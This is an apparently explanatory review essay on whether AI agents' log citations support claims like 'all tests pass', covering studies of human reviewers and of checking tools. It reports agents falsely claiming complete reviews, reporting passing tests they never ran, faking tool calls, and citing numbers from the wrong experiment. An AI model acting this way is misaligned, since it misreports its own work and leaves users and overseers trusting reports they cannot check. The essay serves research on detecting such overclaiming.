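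In May 2025, OpenAI published the instructions it gave codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex. The model cited terminal output by typing an identifier for a block of output and the relevant line numbers. OpenAI instructed it to make sure the line numbers were correct and the lines were directly relevant to the words before the citation. OpenAI also trained the model to provide these citations. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't describe any program that checks whether the cited lines support the claim, and it tells users that they still need to review the code themselves.

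Recording therefore protects the output but doesn't ensure that it supports the claim. If line 212 of the log is "28 passed", some command printed those words, but the model could still have cited them for a claim they don't support.

Even logged output is only as trustworthy as the commands that produced it and the process that recorded it. An agent can run a command that prints "all tests pass" without testing anything, and the log will include that line. An agent that can alter the log could also fake entries. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

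Coding agents now show their work in several ways, and not all of them involve citing a line:

- Since March 2026, each change that GitHub's Copilot agent commits to a project has included a link to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).
- The Codex app has a sidebar with the agent's plan, sources and generated files, as described by Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex App Workspace*.
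- The command-line version of Codex shows summaries of the agent's actions, with a more detailed transcript as an option, according to the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry.

A link to a whole log can't point to the wrong line, but the reader has to find the relevant one. Copilot's commits are also signed and labeled "Verified," according to GitHub's *Track Copilot sessions*. The signature confirms where the commit came from, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the label for confirmation that the tests passed.

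### Four ways to cite "all tests pass" badly

Suppose a payment module has twelve test files containing 340 tests, and an agent's log ends with these steps:

| Step | What the agent did | Last line of output |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Changed the refund code | None |
| 15 | Ran all twelve test files | 340 passed |
| 16 | Changed the refund code again | None |
| 17 | Ran the test file for refunds | 28 passed |
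| 18 | Ran a tool that checks code formatting | All checks passed |

The agent then reports "all tests pass" and adds a citation. It could go wrong in any of the following ways.

| The citation points to | Why it fails | What the reader has to open |
|---|---|---|
| A line beyond the end of the output | The line doesn't exist | The citation |
| "340 passed" (step 15) | The agent changed the code afterwards | The rest of the log, to look for later changes |
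| "28 passed" (step 17) | The run covered one test file of twelve | The command that produced the line, and the project's list of test files |
| "All checks passed" (step 18) | The line comes from the formatting tool | The command that produced the line |

The missing line is the easiest to notice, and the software could catch it automatically. The citation of step 15 is probably the hardest, because the line exists, comes from the right command and covers every test. A reader who opens it will find what they expected from the report. Only the later steps show the problem, and it can be easy to miss even there, because an agent can change files with an ordinary terminal command instead of a step labelled as an edit.

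OpenAI's instructions for codex-1 partly address this by requiring the model to run all the checks listed in a project's AGENTS.md file (a set of instructions for agents) after finishing its code changes. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, and some projects don't have such a file.

The agent never ran all the tests after its last change, so no citation from this log would be valid for the claim "All tests pass." The claim may still be true, but to report honestly, the agent would have to run the full set again or claim only that the refund tests pass.

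Agents do make claims like this without evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found a real session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" without running any. The only commands in its log were text searches through the test files. If the agent had cited one of those searches, the citation would have led to a real line about the project's tests, and a reader who glanced at it might have accepted the claim.

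### How often agents claim work they haven't done

Smyth and colleagues measured false completion claims by giving agents long but feasible review jobs. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service, inspect cloud infrastructure, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's work from its backlog. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, in which the researchers had planted one to four defects. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

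Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each of the eight proprietary models could fit all the files for any one job in its context window, so a lack of space can't explain why those models left files unread.

A program then searched the output of the agent's commands for lines that appeared in only one of the files. If it found a single such line, it counted the file as read. This standard is lenient, since in 17.8% of the runs that passed it for every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines.

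For runs with unread files, a language model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read. The program had already worked out that list from the log, so the model didn't need to interpret the log.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
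| Agent left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Agent left files unread and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Agent left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that it had left files unread. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

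The models differ even more in how often they made an explicitly false claim. Grok-4.6 did so in only 10% of its incomplete runs, because it usually didn't mention the gap, while Qwen3.8-27B did so in 74%. Explicit claims matter most here because a log citation needs a claim to attach to. Even if every agent that had read all the files also claimed a complete review, 409 of the 775 claims of complete review (53%) would have been false.

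Some of the claims overstated how much the model had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had left 46 unopened.

GPT-5.6-terra's report on the same service is harder to classify. The agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A citation of the compile command would have been valid for that claim, but readers would still have been misled about how much the agent had read, because a program can compile a file without the agent seeing its contents.

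A claim about every file is also hard to support with citations. One log line can show that the agent opened one proof, but the claim to have read 240 proofs needs evidence for all 240. An agent that cites one or two of its reading commands supports the claim only partly, even when the claim is true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, at 77%, but their readers knew to look further. These comparisons mix easy and hard jobs, so they don't show how much the unread files contributed. Comparing defects by whether the agent had seen all the evidence for them is more direct. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen it all and 2% when they hadn't.

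#### How far the rates apply

Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed completeness or had only failed to disclose a gap, so the total number of misleading runs varies less than the split between those two categories. Consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, but the task was fairly simple.

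The bigger limitation is the choice of jobs. The researchers made them long and spread the evidence for some defects across several files, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably lead to overclaiming. They also refined the jobs by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The 67.9% rate therefore applies to demanding reviews, and a programmer who asks for a one-line fix should expect far fewer false claims.

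In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate some of the reading to other agents or prohibited them from doing so. Requiring delegation lowered the share of *all* reviews that were misleading from 46% to about 30%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete (195 instead of 342 out of 600). Among the *incomplete* reviews, however, the share that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

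A citation can also go wrong when an agent delegates work. The main agent may see only the other agent's summary, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from such summaries without verifying them. A citation of the summary would point to a real line in the log, but that line would only be the other agent's claim that the work was complete.

Agents may overclaim because of how they are trained. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders reward reports that look successful, and note that OpenAI blamed this for false claims by its earlier o3 model. OpenAI later reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. But 94% of the incomplete reviews by the study's three GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that work, were misleading. The study didn't test whether training causes overclaiming. If it does, training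 could also reward invalid log citations, just as training on users' votes could reward irrelevant links.

### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 agent sessions that developers had recorded during ordinary work on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the commands it ran and its final report.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This share is low mostly because reports are short. The typical session had 59 actions, the typical report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Such a report can't cover more than 7% of the actions, however honest it is. Coverage was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is hardly a warning sign.

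The gap does show how selective an agent is in what it reports and cites. Nearly a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. A log supports such a claim only if it contains a step that tested the outcome, not just a step meant to produce it. In the payment example, step 16 shows that the agent changed the refund code, but not that the change worked.

#### Reports that resemble the plan

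The researchers also asked whether reports drift towards the plan when an agent departs from it. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated

repair = (share of the report that matches the plan, in order) − (share of the report that matches the log, in order)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran them. Both reported actions appear in the plan in the same order, but only one appears in the log, so the repair score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

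The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But scores tended to be higher the further agents departed from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards abandoned plans.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so repair can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the problem. They could have compared the scores with those for randomly swapped reports to show how much of the correlation arises without any drift. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for the idea than it looks, though the idea is still plausible and would explain how an agent that planned to run the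 tests could report that they passed.

#### An unreliable judge

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to compare claims with the logs and find out how many were unsupported, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had marked 66 of these claims as supported, but the researchers rejected 37 of those. Overall, they found support for 36 of the 99 claims. One rejected claim was that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

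The researchers report that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported but draw no conclusions from that rate, which seems right given how often the model was wrong. The hand-checked sample can't supply an overall rate either, because it contains only claims that a simpler matching program couldn't settle. The study is therefore better evidence that unsupported completion claims occur in everyday use than of how common they are.

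### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent's claim can also include a number that is in its files but describes something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents that had each tried to write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. The agents' working files were public, so the researchers could look for the source of each number.

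The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result the paper described, 47 appeared in the files only for something else, and 6 weren't in the files at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values that belonged to something else in the files.

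In one paper, the agent reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the extra operations a quantum computing method needed. The only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step took. Other agents reported a baseline method's score as the proposed method's, or the result of one run as the average of three. These errors resemble the formatting tool citation in the payment example, where the cited line is real but comes from another command.

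#### Why finding the number isn't enough

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This check accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the samples, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files. Wrong numbers can also easily match by chance, since an agent may save thousands of results. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a number in the files.

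Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the words around the number match. It works in four steps:

1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the words near it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the files of results for values that round to that number. It ignores the paper itself, the agent's code and its notes, because a number the agent typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
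3. It scores how well the words around each matching value fit the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The score in the third step is

score = shared words / (√all distinct words × √words in the paper's context)

Suppose the paper's context has nine words, the label of a saved result has four, and they share three. Together they have ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every altered number.

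In one paper, the agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than all the altered numbers, so the program certified it. Another agent reported 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program didn't certify it, and the human reviewers agreed that the number came from the wrong place.

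The two requirements catch different errors. Matching the words raised the share of accepted numbers with proper support from 77% to 92%. Comparing with altered numbers didn't improve on that, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certified from 19% to about 1%.

#### What a certificate is worth

The program's *precision*, the share of certified numbers that human reviewers could trace to the right result, was 92% (78 of 85, with a 95% interval of 84 to 97%). In submissions the researchers had set aside for a final test, it was 27 of 29. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, but they didn't see the program's verdicts while labelling. A certificate shows only that the number came from the right result, so the experiment behind it could still be badly designed.

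The program certified only about a third of the properly supported numbers (its *recall*), so an uncertified number isn't necessarily false. In the final test, the reviewers could trace 19 of the 31 numbers that the program hadn't certified. It often missed supported numbers because a sentence contained several results, which diluted the match, or because a vaguely labelled log line scored higher than the correct one.

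Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the reviewers, made the opposite trade-off to the program. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. This fits Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's experience with their lenient judge. In a comparison sample, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were properly supported.

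Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's Astra agent but only 14% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, even though 99% of Opus's numbers appeared somewhere in its files. The researchers believe this gap reflects how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the program's recall was about 50% both for one of the OpenAI agents and for the others combined. But they chose to draw about 40% of each submission's sample from certified numbers, which pushes the sample's recall towards the same figure for every agent.

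The Astra result suggests that the program's recall varies. If 76% of Astra's numbers received certificates and about 92% of those certificates were right, the program found at least 70% of Astra's supported numbers, twice its usual rate. Astra may simply label its results more clearly, which helps anyone checking them but doesn't mean it makes fewer false claims.

A similar program could check log citations for coding agents, and it would probably catch a citation to a line from the formatting tool. It would be less likely to catch a citation to "340 passed" from a test run before the last edit, because a run after the edit can produce identical text. To catch that, the program would also have to check the order of the steps.

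## What people catch when they review an agent's work

When no program checks an agent's citations, the reader has to decide whether to believe the report. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same completion report with a valid log citation, with an invalid one, and with none. But researchers have studied people reviewing agents' work with different amounts of evidence, and counted the mistakes the reviewers missed.

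### Citations that open the recorded analysis

The closest test comes from data analysis. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop and cites the recorded steps behind its figures. It works like this:

1. The agent calls tools that select visits and run calculations. The tools store the steps and their results in the cells of a *reference table*.
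2. The agent writes its answer and wraps each figure in a tag that names the cell, or the part of a cell, that it relies on.
3. When the user moves the mouse over the figure, a panel opens with the steps and results from that cell.

For example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users leave the shop between adding something to the cart and checking out. The panel shows that the agent selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% of these visitors added something to the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The user can see that 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile visitors. Of those who added something to the cart, about 47% left before reaching the checkout.

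As with log citations, the model chooses which cell to cite, so it could cite the wrong one. The panel is far easier to read than terminal output, so errors may be easier to spot there than in a coding agent's log.

Law and Li work for Adaptive Machines, a company in San Francisco, so they may have a commercial interest in the technique.

#### When every claim was right

For their first experiment, Law and colleagues recruited 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis and randomly assigned 30 to each of three groups. Everyone rated the accuracy of the same ten correct statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements. Another also saw the four pieces of Python code that produced the ten figures, along with their output. The citation group saw each statement with its panel already open, so they didn't have to find it with the mouse.

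The second experiment used 90 new people and the same three groups, but four of the ten statements were wrong.

| Mean rating (−3 to +3) | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Right statements, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot, first experiment | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
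| Reliability of the chatbot, second experiment | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

For correct statements, code and citations each raised ratings significantly in both experiments (p < 0.001), with no significant difference between code and citations. To account for repeated ratings from the same person, the researchers averaged each person's ratings before comparing the groups.

In the first experiment, citations raised ratings by 1.62 points, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Li and Aral found an increase of 0.09 points on a scale with the same number of steps. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. People without an explanation had no way to judge a figure from a dataset they couldn't see, and they had to rate each statement "based on the above information". The panel also showed the supporting number, while readers have to open a web link to look for the support.

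Code did almost as well as citations, which is a little surprising because 17 of the 30 people in the first experiment's code group had no programming experience or called themselves beginners. They may have matched the figures in the statements to figures in the output without following the code. Some may have been reassured just by seeing code. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all the code and all the citations supported the statements.

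#### When the interface marked the errors

Law and colleagues planted two kinds of error in the second experiment. Two statements misreported a correct result. One gave the number of visits from the United States as "over 2,000 times higher" than the number from Colombia, when the calculation gave 1,844. The other two described a calculation that had left out a step. One said that email brought in about 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation covered visitors of all ages.

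The panels for these statements accurately showed what the agent had calculated. In the email example, the panel had no step selecting people aged 45 to 70. The interface also marked the wrong claim in red, along with the part of the panel that conflicted with it. In the design the researchers were testing, a second agent checks the first agent's claims and adds these marks.

With the marks, the average rating for wrong statements fell to −2.17, far below the ratings in the other two groups (p < 0.001 for each comparison). But the experiment didn't test ordinary invalid citations, because the citation group saw every wrong statement with a citation marked in red as a warning that the claim was wrong. An agent that falsely reports "All tests pass" instead presents its citation as support. In the earlier two-by-two table of true and false claims, the right statements belong in the cell for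 true claims with valid citations, and the wrong statements belong in the cell for false claims with evidence that doesn't support them.

The researchers also made sure that all four errors had red marks and none of the correct statements did. A real checker would miss some errors, and readers who had come to rely on the marks might then trust an unmarked error more.

The code group is more informative about unmarked evidence because nothing drew their attention to the errors. When a result was misreported, the correct figure was in the output, and for the other wrong statements, a step was missing from the code. This group still rated wrong statements 1.6 points lower than people given no explanation did. By this measure, showing evidence that didn't support the claim lowered trust, as did adding links to an AI's wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study.

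The code group's average of 0.03 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so many people in the group can't have been sure that the statements were wrong. One of them wrote that "the facts mostly matched the code outputs and calculations, so the insights appear accurate". The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more reliable overall than people with no explanation did, although that difference could be due to chance. The code was on the screen throughout, next to a question about accuracy, unlike a cited log that nobody opens.

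### Reading the whole record

Reviewers who read an agent's full record instead of its citations mostly read steps that are of little use for checking the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by agents that carried out tasks on websites, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Two researchers spent about 20 hours labelling the steps by whether a person would need them to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. The runs averaged 12.26 steps, of which only 3.09 were needed. In the rest, the agent loaded home pages, scrolled, retried failed actions or followed searches that it later abandoned.

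These records are short compared with those of coding agents, whose sessions typically had 59 actions in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. If the share of useful steps were similar, a reviewer would have to find about 15 steps among the 59, but the share may well be different for code.

The definition also leaves out some steps that matter for a false claim, because Zhang and colleagues looked for steps that led to the agent's answer. In the payment module example, the edit after "340 passed" made that result out of date but didn't lead to the claim that all tests pass. A tool that looked only for steps behind the claim could easily leave out the edit.

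#### Errors that people missed in the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. The agent's record lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots alongside. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

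In the first study, 12 people each ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again if they didn't like the result. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final results were wrong in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to add a particular pizza to a shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

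The pizza error is a small example of a false completion claim. The agent recorded that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The record itself was false because part of it consists of the agent's descriptions of its own actions. A citation for the claim would have pointed to a real, relevant line that appeared to support it, and the error was visible only in the browser.

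In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price in six attempts and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

People also didn't always investigate the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and thought this rather defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several checked it only if something in the final answer seemed wrong. This strategy is bad at catching false claims that a task was completed, because they look the same as true ones.

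### Choosing the evidence for the reader

If the full record is too long, an interface can pick out the parts that matter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in their second study, with 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They summarised finished tasks in three ways:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main actions
- a *citation* design, in which a short text justified the answer and its underlined phrases opened highlighted screenshots
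- a *specification*, which listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, also with screenshots.

The full record was available with all three. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, or could say they had too little information, which counted as right for some tasks.

| Design | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Average time |
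|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The designs are hard to compare because each had its own three tasks, and the errors in some tasks may have been easier to find. People with the specification also took longer, which may be why they caught more errors.

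Participants' explanations are more useful here than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, many said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Four mentioned that there was evidence, and one wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This is some of the most direct evidence that the mere presence of evidence also raises trust in agents' work. However, it comes from a few people explaining their own decisions, and the study had no comparison group that was shown no evidence.

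Another participant noticed that only the specification could show that the agent had failed to find something, so the other two designs made the agent's work seem more reliable than it was. All citations share this inability to show what is missing. A log citation, for example, can't show which tests an agent never ran, because the log has no lines for them.

#### A faster review with the same errors

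In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of the designs into one interface. It kept the full record and added highlights, links to the original websites, a short cited summary and a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The study compared this interface with Magentic-UI's ordinary record and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks per interface, two correct and two wrong, and could use the web freely.

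The researchers prepared the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the requirement still got a green tick, so the new interface displayed some false claims as confirmed.

People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The sample is small, so this difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48.

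The reported averages show that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the old interface. In this sample, the redesign didn't increase the number of errors people caught.

With the new interface, participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7, while their confidence in the correct answers they accepted fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71. People using the old interface were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, which could have prompted a second look in real work, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. Each average for wrongly accepted answers comes from only 11 judgements, so the true change could be close to zero or much larger.

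The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to participants' confidence. The cited summary probably contributed less, because most participants didn't use it. The study changed several parts of the interface at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.

#### Live pages with highlights

*HANSEL*, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, shows the pages an agent relied on as live web pages. It restores the agent's filters, searches and scroll positions and highlights the relevant text. In one example, the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there, without setting the other filters again.

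A language model chooses the pages and highlights. It found 86% of the pages that the researchers had labeled as evidence, and 80% of the pages it chose had that label. Two reviewers judged 446 of its 532 highlights (84%) to be valid. Some of the rest were text that came from a model's reasoning and didn't appear on the page. So even a tool for checking an agent's work can produce invalid citations.

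Fourteen people recruited at a university used HANSEL for four tasks and a baseline interface for another four. The baseline gave the agent's answer with ordinary links to its sources, and both interfaces included the full record of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to find the right answer themselves.

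| Result | Baseline | HANSEL | Tasks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 168 seconds | 130 seconds | The 88 that participants got right |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 | The 88 that participants got right |
| Correct answers submitted | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) | All 112 |
| Correct answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | The 56 with a wrong agent answer |
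| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 | All 112 |

The time and effort figures cover only tasks that participants got right. This could be misleading, because the people who succeed with one interface may find the tasks easier than those who succeed with the other. The researchers repeated the time analysis on all 112 tasks and found almost the same saving, about 45 seconds. They don't report a similar check for effort, so the effort result is less certain.

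The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.29). The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 22, even before accounting for repeated answers from the same people. But confidence rose by more than a point on the seven-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some people may have trusted the evidence too much. Some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected steps, without checking whether those steps were right.

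HANSEL also changed how people checked. Participants finished half of the tasks they got right without leaving HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 in the baseline. Baseline users kept going to an ordinary browser, often to repeat the agent's search, and they started there in 10 of the 42 tasks, while nobody using HANSEL did. Selected evidence seems to replace some independent searching. This saved time without clearly reducing accuracy, but the participants knew that a researcher was watching and had asked for correct answers. People working alone might skip the search without examining the evidence as carefully.

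The two studies had similar results for wrong answers. Across both studies, participants dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the ordinary interfaces and 32 of 52 using the redesigned ones. These totals are only a rough guide because the studies measured slightly different things. The redesigns could still be a useful improvement, but the results give little reason to think that better-organised evidence is enough for people to catch most errors.

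### When the checks really do pass

In the studies so far, the agent's account of its work was often wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a different problem, where people conclude too much from genuine evidence.

The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Several described checking less as the system kept succeeding, or looking only at whether the final product worked. One discovered that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, and said this "snapped me out of it". An invalid citation can therefore make people more careful if they discover that it's invalid.

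In the main study, 36 people who could program in Python each used a coding agent to complete six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a visible fault that made automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, a fault that the checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but they could also read it, run their own examples and question the agent.

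One task was to add up gym members' charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced how far they got:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
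|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without following this sequence. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people only checked in a general way, for example by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Counting how often people check would therefore greatly overstate their care. In five tasks, participants had output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

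Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. One participant said of the automatic checks and some test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Catch rates varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged two gym classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The overall rate of 39% is therefore specific to these six defects. Catch rates rose with programming experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

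These results suggest that even a valid log citation can mislead. For example, an agent may correctly report that all tests pass and cite the full run, but if no test covers refunds, the reader may wrongly conclude that the code works. The study had no group without the automatic checks, so it doesn't show how much the passing result added to people's confidence. Participants also ran the checks themselves, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's report of the result.

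#### Whether a failure makes people more careful

Participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half of the study, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. Between the halves, the researchers showed them which of their first three solutions were wrong. Participants were no more likely to check in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may also have helped. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed.

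A visible failure may have a similar but briefer effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. The paper's overall figure for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 fixes, but these two groups add up to 13.

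If the effect is real, it would make occasional false reports harder to catch. When an agent's reports are usually true, its users see a long run of successes between failures, and their caution would have worn off by the time a false report arrived.

### What the comparisons isolate

Most of these researchers weren't trying to measure the presence effect.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Evidence shown with wrong answers | Was there a group without evidence? |
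|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues, first experiment | No explanation, code or citations | No answers were wrong | Yes |
| Law and colleagues, second experiment | The same, with errors marked in red for the citation group | An accurate record that conflicted with the claim | Yes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Three kinds of summary, each with its own tasks | Screenshots chosen to support the agent's account | No |
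| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The ordinary record, or the record with several additions | Screenshots, with ticks based on the agent's account | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary source links, or live pages with highlights | Pages the agent had relied on | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Whether the code was right, and whether the checks revealed a fault | A genuine pass, for silent defects | No |

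Only Law and colleagues included people who saw no evidence. In their second experiment, the citations appeared together with the red marks, so the drop in ratings for wrong statements can't be attributed to the citations alone. The comparison between code and no explanation is cleaner because the researchers added the code without marking the errors. The code raised ratings of correct statements by 1.3 points and lowered ratings of wrong ones by 1.6, so it helped people tell them apart. But a page of code and output differs from a citation, which is attached to a particular claim.

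Grunde-McLaughlin et al. and Zhang et al. compared whole interfaces, so their results can help a designer choose between those interfaces but can't show whether a citation by itself makes a false report more believable. Dissanayake et al. kept the interface the same and changed the quality of the code, so their results show what people miss but not which part of the display led them to miss it.

The materials from Law and colleagues could test an ordinary invalid citation with only small changes. The wrong statements could have the same blue highlighting as the right ones, and the panel could stay closed until the participant hovered over the claim. The statement about email traffic would then resemble the citation of "28 passed" for a claim about all 340 tests.

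## Whether the finding carries over from web citations to log citations

Without a direct test, the argument that log citations make false completion claims easier to accept has to borrow from the research on web links. It has four premises:

1. Invalid citations raise readers' trust in AI answers.
2. Readers take a log citation as the same kind of sign as a web citation.
3. Readers who trust a report more check the log less.
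4. When readers check the log less, they accept more false completion claims.

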